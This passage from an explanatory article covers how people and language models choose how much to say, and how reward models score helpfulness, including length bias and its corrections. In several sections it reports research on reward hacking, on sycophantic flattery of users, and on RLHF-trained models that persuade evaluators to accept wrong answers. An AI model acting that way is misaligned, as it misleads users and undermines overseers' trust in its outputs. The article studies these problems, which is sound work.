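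4. Work out how useful each possible answer would be to the asker, averaged over the goals they might have. Hawkins and colleagues based this on ratings from other participants. For someone who wanted the unavailable item, the good substitute scored 57 out of 100, the similar item 36 and the unrelated one 24.
5. Choose an answer according to its utility, where higher-scoring answers are more likely:

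utility = (1 − β) × informativeness + β × usefulness − w × items mentioned

Informativeness is how well the customer can tell from the answer what is in stock, whether or not they care. The weight β sets how much usefulness matters relative to informativeness, and w is the penalty for each additional item mentioned.

Linglib contains a simplified version with numbers for the bar. It sets the goal probabilities by hand, at 5/8 for iced tea and 1/8 for each of the other drinks, and measures usefulness on a scale from 0 to 10. The utilities below use 0.96 for both β and w, the values Hawkins and colleagues fitted for this experiment.

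| Answer | Usefulness | Items mentioned | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 3.40 | 0 | 3.18 |
| "No, but we have iced coffee" | 5.56 | 1 | 4.32 |
| "No, but we have soda" | 4.24 | 1 | 3.05 |
| "No, but we have Chardonnay" | 3.31 | 1 | 2.17 |
| "No, but we have" all three | 7.13 | 3 | 3.97 |

The full list is the most useful answer because it helps the customer whatever they want. Iced coffee alone has a higher utility only because the list is penalized for mentioning two more items. If the penalty per item were less than about 0.78 instead of 0.96, the bartender should give the full list. The better answer therefore depends on how much weight effort gets relative to effect, and Hawkins and colleagues had to estimate that weight from people's replies.

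The full model includes more possible answers and calculates the probabilities of the goals instead of having them set by hand. It predicts that 62% of replies will offer the good substitute, 22% will be a bare "no", 14% will offer the similar item, and almost none will list everything or offer something unrelated. This matches the order of people's preferences, but the model underestimates how often people list everything, which they did about once for every five times they offered only the good substitute. The simplified version overestimates how often they do, ranking the full list second.

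In a small study of questions about credit cards, the model predicted a full list in 12%, 66% or 75% of answers, depending on how the asker worded the question. People's replies showed a similar pattern.

Less encouragingly, the weights changed between experiments. The fitted β was 0.96 for stories like the iced tea one but 0.29 for those like the blanket one. In the model, the first value means that people care almost entirely about usefulness, and the second that they care mostly about informativeness. The two tasks are very similar, and nothing in the model explains why the weight fell so far. PRIOR-PQ is a convincing account of how someone could get from a question to a goal, but its weights for one kind of question may not apply to another.

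### The same questions for language models

Tsvilodub and colleagues also gave their stories to language models from 2022, including GPT-3 and the first version of ChatGPT. These models tended to list every available option. The table shows some of the results for stories like the blanket one. Its rows do not add up to 100% because it leaves out the other types of reply.

| | Best substitute only | Full list | No alternative |
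|---|---|---|---|
| People | 33% | 3% | 8% |
| GPT-3, no example | 6% | 42% | 0% |
| GPT-3, reasoning explained | 28% | 39% | 0% |
| GPT-3, sample answer | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3, both | 45% | 9% | 0% |

GPT-3 could evidently select the useful option but did not do so by default. Without help, it listed everything in 42% of its answers, even though the researchers made the task easier by always putting the best substitute first. When they explained the reasoning in another story without giving the answer, GPT-3 became much better at picking out the best substitute but still gave nearly as many full lists. Showing it a sample answer almost eliminated them.

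These models are long out of date, so we can infer little from their results about current assistants. Tsvilodub and colleagues later tested a newer model, GPT-4o mini, on one part of the task: rating how satisfied someone would be with each alternative, as people had done for PRIOR-PQ. Its average ratings closely matched people's, with an R² of 0.92 for the iced tea stories and 0.87 for the blanket stories, where 1 would be a perfect match. A small model from 2024 could therefore supply the ratings needed for the fourth step. It might still mention the Chardonnay, because a model can rate every option correctly and then list them all.

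Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that the effort of typing may explain part of the difference between people's answers and models' answers. Their participants couldn't copy and paste from the story, so they had to type each extra item, while a language model makes no comparable effort. They propose adding a penalty for length to make the models' answers more like people's. If they are right, people give short answers partly to save themselves effort, as people with analogue watches do when they round the time.

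### Remarks that seem too obvious to make

Listing the whole menu takes up the customer's time and can suggest things the bartender doesn't mean. A hearer who presumes a remark is relevant may look for a point even when there isn't one. *Why are you telling me this?* (Rees, Reksnes and Rohde, 2026) reports four experiments on this, with a total of 777 people.

In their stories, a girl called Suzy tells her father about her day, with remarks such as "I saw that the library walls are blue." She is describing either her own school, just after the summer holidays, or the Prime Minister's office, which she visited on a school trip. Participants then said whether they thought things had been the same or different a few months earlier. If Suzy knows the place well, a good reason to mention the walls is that someone has repainted them.

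In all four experiments, people were more likely to infer a change when Suzy was talking about her school. Starting the remark with "Hey, guess what" made no clear difference, so the remark alone seems enough to make some hearers look for a point. People also inferred a change more often after reading that Suzy was quiet, presumably because a quiet person needs a better reason to speak.

Participants often did not draw inferences of this kind, as at most about half of the answers in any condition indicated a change. Rees and colleagues note that participants were only overhearing the conversation and knew little about it. The extra inferences about quiet Suzy mostly concerned the Prime Minister's office, and she could not have known what had changed there. The researchers suspect that participants sensed some further meaning and could report it only by answering "different". The experiments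 are therefore better evidence that people look for a point in an answer than of what they take that point to be.

Looking for a point may also take effort. People were slower to answer "yes" when it meant things had changed than when it meant they had stayed the same. But there was no such difference for "no", and reading times for the remarks were inconclusive.

An unnecessary detail in an assistant's answer could have the same effect. If someone asks when a museum opens and the answer adds that the café is open, they may conclude that something else is closed. If that is false, the detail has misled them, which is worse than taking two seconds to read. The results for quiet Suzy suggest that this is more likely with an assistant that usually gives short answers. People used to long answers may have learned not to infer much from any one sentence.

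### From a sentence to a page

People in these experiments rarely gave more than a sentence or two, and they usually had a good idea of what the asker wanted. Users often tell an assistant much less about what they want. Suppose that in the simplified bar model, the customer's question gave no clue to their goal, so that they were equally likely to want any of the four drinks. The utility of giving the full list would rise from 3.97 to 5.35, while that of offering only iced coffee would fall slightly to 4.20. The bartender should then give the full list, even though the penalty for each item is unchanged. An assistant that knows little about its user likewise has a reason to cover more possibilities. It could also ask what the user needs, as a few participants did.

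PRIOR-PQ's measure of the effort of mentioning an item is harder to apply to an assistant, because it combines the effort of typing the item with the effort of reading it, and only the reading matters for an assistant. Leaving out the typing would reduce the effort counted for each item, which favours longer answers than people type. But shortening a long answer takes a human writer extra work, just as rounding does for someone with a digital watch, so people may send longer explanations than their readers need because they don't have time to cut them. Human answers are therefore a doubtful guide to how long an assistant's answers should be.

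A page of text also differs from a list of three drinks in ways that a fixed penalty per item doesn't capture. Readers can skip paragraphs they don't need, but they have to find the ones they do, and a later paragraph may depend on an earlier one.

These studies show what people consider a suitable answer and how they adjust it to the asker's apparent needs. They could not test whether a fitting answer benefited the asker, because the askers were experimenters or characters in a story. The stranger in the Paris park, for example, had no real appointment.

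## How reward models define and score helpfulness

The people in those experiments had to work out what someone needed and then write an answer, whereas the judges who supply preference comparisons only choose between existing answers. A reward model learns to predict their choices, so what it scores as helpful depends first on what developers tell the judges to look for.

### What judges are told

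In 2022 OpenAI had about 40 contractors judge answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It told them that a helpful answer follows the user's intention, even if the question is badly worded, helps with their task, and doesn't ramble. These criteria covered both effect and effort, but OpenAI gave no rule for weighing them against each other. It also told contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness when they labelled training data, but reversed that order for its final evaluations.

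Anthropic left more to its judges, mostly letting them decide what "helpful" meant. To collect its helpfulness data that year, it had crowdworkers ask a model for help with tasks of their own choosing and pick the more helpful of two replies at each turn. Because they had asked for the help themselves, they were in a good position to know what they wanted.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate procedure. Its dataset contains over 40,000 comparisons by more than 6,400 judges in 77 countries. The prompts come from real conversations with chatbots, so the judges assess answers to other people's questions. They may check facts with a search engine but may not use AI tools.

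Judges first rate each answer from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, complexity of language, verbosity and overall helpfulness. A perfectly helpful answer acts on the request "accurately, and to the point without any unnecessary information". A high verbosity rating does not count as a fault, and judges rate verbosity "under the context of the length expectations set by the prompt". A plain "yes" to a yes/no question is succinct, while one that restates the question and adds an explanation is verbose.

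The judges then choose the better answer and say whether it is slightly better, better or much better. Overall helpfulness matters most, followed by correctness and clarity. The verbosity rating should usually have no direct influence. Instead, judges penalise irrelevant detail as a lack of clarity and missing information as a lack of completeness. This is close to relevance theory, where padding takes effort to process without adding effect and an omission reduces effect. If two answers are otherwise tied, judges should slightly prefer the shorter one, so effort breaks ties much as it does in Unger and Buschmeier's model. The instructions are less clear about relevant information that adds little, such as the museum's history. One judge could treat it as irrelevant and another as a welcome extra.

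Wang and colleagues also ask judges to weigh mistakes by their impact instead of counting them. In their example, someone asks who won the 2024 European football championship. One answer correctly names Spain but gets the date and the city wrong. The other gets the date and city right but says England won. The first answer is better despite having more errors, because the user wanted to know the winner. Sperber and Wilson defend Mary's "120 miles" on similar grounds.

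Judges skip some prompts, including requests for medical, legal or financial advice. This avoids training on risky material but also leaves out many of the questions where a false conclusion would do the most harm.

### From comparisons to a score

Developers usually turn these verdicts into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians first used for ranking things by paired comparisons. It gives each answer a reward r and assumes that the chance of a judge preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

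P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, it is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same number to both rewards doesn't change the probability, so a reward of 4 means little unless we know the rewards of other answers to the same prompt.

Wang and colleagues built the reward model by adding a layer to a language model, Llama 3.3. The layer converts the language model's internal state at the end of an answer into a single number. Training adjusts the whole network so that the formula assigns a higher probability to the judges' actual choices. They used a version of the method that gives more weight to strong preferences.

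The formula doesn't include a judge's reasons for preferring an answer. The ten-word and 150-word answers about the museum have effects of 8 and 9 units and take 2.5 and 37.5 seconds to read. Suppose judges prefer the longer one 73% of the time, so its reward is higher by 1. We would expect that if they valued the extra unit of effect and ignored the extra 35 seconds of reading. But the percentage, and so the gap the reward model learns, would be the same if they subtracted 0.1 units for each extra second, or 3.5 in total, and added 3.5 units because the longer answer looked thorough.

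How well a reward model scores answers can depend heavily on what its judges reward. Wang and colleagues asked judges to consider comments and style as well as correctness when comparing answers to coding prompts. A reward model trained only on these nearly 9,000 comparisons picked the correct program from pairs in the JudgeBench benchmark 54.8% of the time, barely better than guessing. A model trained on an earlier dataset with no coding prompts got the same score. The researchers suggest that their judges' verdicts reflect everyday programming, where readable code matters, while the benchmark tests only whether the code works.

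Flaws in the score become more serious when developers train an assistant to maximise it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to compression. A reward model reduces many qualities to one number, so very different answers, such as a valid proof and a fabricated argument, can get the same score. The score still tends to reflect features that are easy to detect and produce, like length, formatting and agreement with the user. Training then leads the assistant to produce more of them, because doing so raises its reward. The assistant also moves towards kinds of answers that the judges rarely saw, where the reward model's predictions are least reliable. Developers usually limit this by subtracting a penalty based on the KL divergence between the assistant's outputs and those of the model it started from, but the penalty doesn't correct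 the flaws in the score.

### What developers say they want

Judges' instructions are for producing data. Developers also publish descriptions of how they want their assistants to behave, and these now define helpfulness by what users are trying to achieve.

OpenAI describes how its models should behave in its Model Spec. The first version, from 2024, included the default "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Model Spec*), but this default doesn't specify how to weigh thoroughness against efficiency. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) explained why it set defaults. Someone who asks for code may want a detailed explanation or only something that runs. A model could in theory work out which from general principles, but OpenAI thought this was impractical and expected it to make the model less predictable. The user's instructions,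 or sometimes just the context, could override the defaults.

A year later, OpenAI dropped most of its detailed guidance on style. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model should now adapt its style to people's preferences. The current Model Spec, published in October 2026, is based on faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI describes as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them". A new section covers how the model should use conversations, memories and other context to work out what someone wants.

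OpenAI distinguishes helpfulness from pleasing the user. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's criticism of a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". GPT, as OpenAI now calls the model, should also consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think again. For instance, someone who wants help with an angry email might later regret sending it. GPT can point this out, but it should not treat its guess about what the user would decide on reflection as a decision the user has already made. When a request is ambiguous, GPT should try to cover the possible meanings, which fits the result for the bartender who doesn't know what the customer wants.

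Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, also starts from the user's aims. It distinguishes what someone immediately wants from the goal behind the request. Someone who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention other bugs it notices. Anthropic also wants Claude to respect standards that users would not think to state, such as staying in the programming language they are already using. It considers needless caveats and unrequested lectures failings. It accepts reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but Claude should take it into account if they have said they want to improve.

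Neither company specifies how much extra effort a given amount of detail justifies. Examples could partly make up for this by showing when to stop adding detail, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers and do not teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The documents also describe what the companies are aiming for, and Newsroom America reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not fully achieve this yet.

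### How these standards compare with relevance theory

| | Relevance theory | HelpSteer3 judges | Reward model | Developers' documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose beliefs change? | The reader's | The user's, as a judge imagines them | Nobody's: it predicts a verdict | The user's |
| Must the change be true? | Yes, to count as a gain | Accuracy is one criterion among several | Only as far as judges reward truth | Yes, under separate rules on honesty |
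| Whose effort counts? | The reader's | The user's in principle, the judge's in practice | Whatever affected the verdict | The user's |
| Individual or average? | One person at one time | A consensus of three judges | An average for each prompt | An individual, judged from context |

In relevance theory, a false conclusion does not count as a gain. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues tell judges assessing correctness to check first whether an answer does everything the prompt asks and then whether its facts are right. These two criteria usually agree, but they conflict when a user's request rests on a mistake. In that case, judges should prefer the answer that points out the mistake. The search engine also helps, because judges can use it to find out more than the user knows, as they would need to in Benz's strike example.

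Effort is harder for a judge to assess on the user's behalf. HelpSteer3 judges read both answers closely and write 50 to 250 words about the helpfulness of each, so they read very differently from a user who needs one fact quickly. It isn't obvious how this affects their verdicts. They may resent long answers because there is more to check, or they may not mind the length because they are paid to read. Judges also see the two answers side by side, so they can see what the longer one adds, which a user given only the shorter one wouldn't know was missing. This could contribute to length bias.

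The last row of the table matters most for relevance theory, because the theory defines an answer's relevance relative to a particular reader. A reward model scores an answer based on the conversation so far, so it can account for readers only through what they have written. If a nurse and a patient type the same question about beta blockers, the same answer gets the same score for both.

Researchers can remove differences between readers even earlier, when they process the verdicts. Suppose five judges compare a short answer with a long one. Three find the short one slightly better because it saves time. The other two find the long one much better because it would save them a wasted trip. On a scale from −3 (the short answer is much better) to 3 (the long answer is much better), the five verdicts average 0.6, which favours the long answer. But Wang and colleagues keep only the three verdicts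 that agree most closely, so they would record the short answer as slightly better. If there were only three judges and one disagreed this strongly with the other two, they would discard the comparison as too subjective.

This filter is a sensible way to catch careless judges, and a lone dissenter on a question of fact has often missed something. But judges may disagree about what someone needs simply because people need different things. The filter also contributes to the high agreement between judges in the final dataset, as the researchers acknowledge, so that agreement is weak evidence that readers want the same answer.

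### Why use preferences at all?

Preference data is much more practical than the measures of effect and effort discussed earlier, because a judge only has to pick one of two answers, without saying what the reader gains. This fits Sperber and Wilson's view that judgments of relevance are comparative.

Preferences also indicate how much reading effort a given benefit is worth, which relevance theory leaves open. A judge who prefers the ten-word answer about the museum has decided that the extra detail in a longer one isn't worth the extra reading. A reward model learns the judges' trade-off, which may not suit a particular reader but is at least based on how people weigh real answers.

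Some evidence suggests that judges do think about effort. Wang and colleagues searched the judges' short explanations of their preferences for keywords. About half contained a word connected with clarity, such as "clear", "repetitive" or "unnecessary", and 31.2% contained one connected with length. This was probably an undercount, since they looked only for common words. The length words included "thorough" and "comprehensive" as well as "concise", so the count doesn't show which way length influenced the judges.

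Many requests also have no answer that a developer could check. The quality of a story, for example, depends on its pace and originality, and asking people which of two stories they prefer is a reasonable way to judge it. Relevance theory is less useful here because it is hard to list the true conclusions a reader should draw from a good story.

Training on preferences has worked in some respects. OpenAI's judges preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. That comparison is circular, because the model was trained to give answers that people prefer. TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, provides better evidence. InstructGPT models gave truthful and informative answers to its questions about twice as often as GPT-3.

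### Approval without a positive effect

Approval is a poor guide to helpfulness when people like answers that do them no good. The best-studied case is sycophancy, in which an assistant flatters users or agrees with them at the expense of helping them. Suppose someone wrongly believes that their business plan is sound, and an assistant tells them it is. The answer takes very little effort to process, but it has no positive effect because it strengthens a false belief. Without the truth condition, it would count as highly relevant under relevance theory.

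Agreement is not always sycophantic. A developer who penalised all agreement would also discourage answers that usefully confirm a true suspicion, like the reply about Ethan's cookbook.

In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that agreeing with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which reply a judge preferred in Anthropic's early helpfulness comparisons. They also tested the reward model Anthropic had used for Claude 2 on common misconceptions, and it scored a well-written answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because the bare correction gave no explanation and so offered the reader less. When the correction explained the mistake, the reward model usually scored it higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

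In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues reported two experiments on how sycophantic answers affect the people who read them. Some of the 1,604 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The researchers could not know who was right in each real conflict, so some participants may have been justified in feeling more confident. But the chatbot had only one side's account, so it had no good grounds for increasing anyone's confidence.

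In 2025, Steve Rathje and colleagues found something similar for political opinions. In experiments with more than 3,000 people, participants preferred chatbots that agreed with them to chatbots that challenged them. Short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made their views more extreme and more certain, yet they tended to regard it as unbiased. The researchers also separated two parts of sycophancy, and found that validation mainly explained why people enjoyed the conversations, while one-sided facts mainly explained why their views shifted. Each of those facts could be true, like the statement that the Palace had received foreign newspapers. A judge who checked every sentence would then find no error, even though the reader came away with a distorted picture.

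People can also approve of a wrong answer that doesn't flatter them, because they miss the mistake. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave evaluators between three and ten minutes to decide whether models' answers were correct. Training the models on human feedback made evaluators more likely to accept the answers but did not make the answers more accurate. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and by 18 points for programming tasks. The models had become more convincing, for example by selecting evidence that appeared to support a wrong answer.

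In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and later concluded that this had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Tests with users before the release had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

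It may matter who judges the answers. A user who rates their own conversation knows what they needed but can be swayed by praise. A HelpSteer3 judge has no stake in someone else's business plan, so should find it easier to prefer an answer that points out the plan's flaws. But that judge has to guess what the user already knew and how much detail they had time for. A developer could ask both to rate the same answers. If the user approves of an answer and the HelpSteer3 judge does not, the answer may be flattering the user, or the judge may have misunderstood what the user needed.

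## Length bias in reward models and automatic judges

A reward model that always scored the longer of two answers higher would agree with most verdicts in many sets of preference comparisons. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined three such sets. In WebGPT, people compared answers to general questions. In a set from the technical site Stack Exchange, the preferred answer was the one with more upvotes. In RLCD, a language model was instructed to write good and bad replies. The longer answer was preferred in 56% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the set.

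These are small majorities, but the reward models trained on them depended heavily on length. Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently each model ranked its training pairs. For most pairs the two scores stayed close, so the model had learned little from them. The longer answer was usually the preferred one in pairs the model ranked confidently and correctly, while the shorter answer was usually preferred in pairs it ranked confidently but wrongly. Length is easy to learn, and the models relied on it when they didn't learn subtler patterns.

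### How training makes answers longer

Because training makes high-scoring answers more likely, an assistant trained against such a reward model writes longer answers. Singhal and colleagues measured the result by training small Llama models against their reward models. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer preferred in the data | 56% | 60% | 63% |
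| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| The same, with a reward for length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |

To measure how much of the gain in reward was due to length, the researchers grouped answers by length into 20-token bins and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. On WebGPT, rewards for answers of similar length hardly increased.

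For the last row, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only how close an answer came to a target length. Training with this formula worked about as well as training with the learned reward. The judges were language models, which may favour length, but that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, length-only training produced answers of 118 tokens. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer answers, at 141 tokens, but won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for straying from the starting model prevented mere repetition and led to more descriptive answers. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the learned reward models added little than that the judges reward only length.

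Wei Shen and colleagues found in 2023 that reward models could learn to score longer answers higher even when the extra text didn't help, according to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026). In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tested ten widely used reward models on detailed, ordinary and concise answers from GPT-4. All ten gave detailed answers the highest average score and concise answers the lowest.

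### Padding or information?

That ranking doesn't prove that the reward models were biased, because the detailed answers may have told readers more. Singhal and colleagues concede the same about their own results. To find a bias, researchers have to change an answer's length while keeping its content the same.

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, tested process reward models, which score each step of a solution to a mathematical problem. They lengthened steps without changing their meaning, either by duplicating text or by having a language model reword them. The longer versions got higher scores, which is an error however one weighs effects against effort.

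Hu and colleagues tested whole answers, with GPT-4 as the judge. They start from the win rate, which is the share of prompts for which a judge prefers a model's answer to a reference answer. The judge's view of an answer's quality, they propose, depends on the sum of two things:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability is the probability that the judge finds the answer acceptable, given qualities such as correctness, consistency and tone, and it does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured as entropy, and it usually grows with length.

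Hu and colleagues varied one component at a time and compared the results with GPT-4's ordinary answers. Pasting the same answer three times added length but no information, and the win rate fell below 50%. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost more often than they won, although their information mass was similar to that of ordinary answers. GPT-4's win rate was 16% when it was told to be concise and 66% when it was told to be detailed. They conclude that longer answers win more often mainly because they contain more information.

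This is good evidence that GPT-4 did not simply reward length. But the experiments show only that each component matters, not that quality is their sum, and an instruction to be detailed could also make answers more accurate. Information mass is also a poor substitute for cognitive effects because it depends only on the text, not on what the reader already knows. The formula subtracts nothing for effort, so if two answers are equally desirable, the one with more information always scores higher, even when nobody wants that information. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, the task was to decide whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 preferred an answer of more than 575 words, while people preferred a much shorter one.

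They also compared the TÜLU 2 model before and after direct preference optimisation, which trains an assistant on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. Training made answers about 40% longer and raised the largest model's win rate against the usual reference answers by 8.3 points. Against reference answers of similar length, the gain was 7.0 points. For the smallest model, the gains were 4.7 and 3.2 points. The two sets of references differ in difficulty, so these gains are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that most of the improvement did not depend on having the longer answer.

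Reward models and automatic judges therefore favor longer answers partly in error and partly because of their content, in proportions that differ between models. Even the preference based on content can be misplaced, because a judge may reward information that the reader already has or doesn't need. Comparing answers with the same content but different lengths exposes the bias toward length itself, but not the reward for unneeded information.

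### Newer reward models

Developers have since tried to remove the preference for length, and some reward models are now biased toward short answers instead. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, whose solutions can get longer without becoming more or less correct. They had a language model solve each problem many times and kept one correct and one incorrect solution, which averaged 171 and 184 words. The same language model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

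| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The oldest model did no better than chance when the solutions were of similar length, and did well when the correct solution was verbose only because it favoured longer text. The four newer models did worse when the correct solution was verbose. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that the newer models' developers had curated to remove the preference for length.

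Under relevance theory, these models are right to rank the concise solution above the verbose one, but wrong to rank an incorrect solution above either, since saving the reader effort can't make up for a false conclusion. Part of the drop may be justified, however, because a small language model told to add explanation and context could have introduced mistakes or muddle.

The newer models' scores still rose with length on RewardBench 2, a broad benchmark for reward models, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. Some of that rise may be deserved, because longer answers to varied questions often contain more. Taken alone, this correlation and the mathematics results would lead a developer to opposite conclusions about whether the models favour length.

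### Penalties for length

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount for every token or word:

corrected reward = reward − λ × length

A per-word penalty resembles the rule that subtracts points for each second of reading, but it also has to cancel the reward model's length bias. Suppose a reward model gives the ten-word and 150-word answers about the museum 8 and 9 points for their effects, then adds 0.01 points per word. The longer answer leads by 2.4 points, 1.4 of which come from the length bias. A penalty of 0.01 per word cancels the bias, but the longer answer still leads by 1, as if reading took no effort. If the developer also wants to subtract 0.1 points for each second of reading, at four words per second, the penalty has to rise by 0.025 per word. The total penalty is then 0.035 per word, and the shorter answer leads by 2.5.

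A developer who sees only the final scores can't tell how much of a length penalty corrects for bias and how much accounts for the reader's effort. The part that accounts for effort covers only the effort of reading, not the effort of working out what a short answer, like the one about the flexible ticket, leaves unsaid.

Length penalties can also disrupt training. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, they often stopped the reward from improving at all. The penalties worked on RLCD, where answers averaged 72 tokens instead of 94, but judges preferred these answers to those from ordinary training only 44% of the time.

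### Length-controlled win rates

Other corrections change how researchers compare finished assistants. In 2024, Yann Dubois and colleagues introduced the length-controlled win rate for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to 805 instructions. It works in three steps:

1. Collect the judge's verdicts on two models' answers.
2. Fit a regression that predicts those verdicts, with the difference in length as one of its terms.
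3. Set the length term to zero and calculate the win rate that the regression then predicts.

In a simplified version, suppose the regression gives a model 0.5 points for general quality and 1 point for its longer answers. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the total of 1.5 points into a win rate of 82%. Without the length term, the win rate is 62%.

According to Borisov and colleagues, the adjustment brought AlpacaEval's rankings closer to those of Chatbot Arena, where people vote. But the length term can also absorb the effect of useful content that tends to come with length. If longer answers win because they include the museum's next opening time, a regression that uses only word counts may attribute the wins to length. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that this matters. The table shows win rates against GPT-4's ordinary answers.

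| Instruction to GPT-4 | People as judges | GPT-4 as judge | GPT-4, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 11% | 16% | 35% |
| Be detailed | 62% | 66% | 54% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 67% | 70% | 49% |

In every row, the adjusted figures are further from people's verdicts than the raw figures are, so the adjustment removed something people cared about. The raw figures could still be wrong, because people may overvalue length too.

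Hu and colleagues' alternative, AdapAlpaca, compares each answer with a reference answer from the same band of lengths, such as 200 to 400 words. GPT-4's verdicts then came within about a point of people's. The bands are wide, so a 30-word answer could still be compared with one of 190 words. More importantly, matching lengths shows which of two answers of similar length is better, but not whether the question called for that length. If two answers each took 600 words to say whether a museum opens on Monday, the comparison would not show that both were too long.

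### Removing length from the score

A third group of corrections changes the reward model itself. Fein and colleagues average its internal states separately for verbose and concise correct solutions, and take the difference between the averages as the direction that represents length. They then remove the component in that direction from the model's internal state for each answer before the model scores it. AllenAI's model went from 56% to 76% on verbose solutions and barely changed on concise ones. DeBERTa fell from 84% to 47% on verbose solutions, which suggests that it had relied on little except length.

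Zheng and colleagues train a second network to detect length and wordy style. They add random noise to its input so that it can't easily rely on meaning. They then subtract its output and a small length penalty from the reward model's score. When the corrected model chose the best of 16 solutions by Llama 3 70B, average accuracy on two sets of problems rose from 57.9% to 61.5%, and the chosen solutions were 41% shorter. A length penalty alone raised accuracy to only 58.2% and shortened the solutions by 10%.

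Of these methods, only a length penalty can represent processing effort, and only roughly. Length-controlled win rates remove the statistical association between length and winning, which is a mistake if longer answers tell people more. Fein and colleagues' method has the more defensible aim of making length irrelevant when answers are equally correct. But a score that ignores length leaves out the effort of reading padding.

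The right length also depends on the question, which is a problem for any correction based on an average. Fein and colleagues tested an earlier method by Huang and colleagues that estimates the relation between reward and length across all prompts. It reduced the average size of the overall correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. However, an assistant's training depends on comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Among 64 answers to the same prompt, the average size of the correlation went from 0.10 to 0.12, and for four of the five reward models it was now negative.

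### Side effects of shorter answers

Correcting one bias can make others worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model against the Skywork-Llama reward model with penalties of 0, 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens. As the penalty rose, average response length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions that the model answers in its own words, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its confidence also became less accurate at predicting whether its answers were right. These changes did not occur without the penalty, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause them.

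One likely reason is that expressing doubt takes words, and reward models already give it lower scores. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 23 percentage points. A length penalty further discourages such phrases. A justified warning is a worthwhile effect for a reader because it shows how far to rely on the answer. The fall in accuracy is harder to explain, and the experiment involved only one small assistant and one reward model.

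Lamparth and colleagues also looked for a link between length and sycophancy. They analysed 14,375 replies by eight language models to people who had described a conflict online and been judged at fault by other users. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. Disagreement presumably needs more explanation, so a length penalty could favour agreement. In their training runs, though, sycophancy did not change significantly.

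No score calculated on a fixed set of answers can reliably show whether a correction to a reward model has succeeded or has shifted the problem elsewhere. Training leads the assistant to new answers, which depend on the model it started from. The proof gives a case where the same reward model with the same correction succeeds for one starting model and harms another, although every score on the fixed set is identical. Developers therefore have to train an assistant with the corrected reward, or at least use the reward to select answers, and then measure length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness together. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on corrections, and none reported enough to rule out such a shift.

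### Questions that need only a short answer

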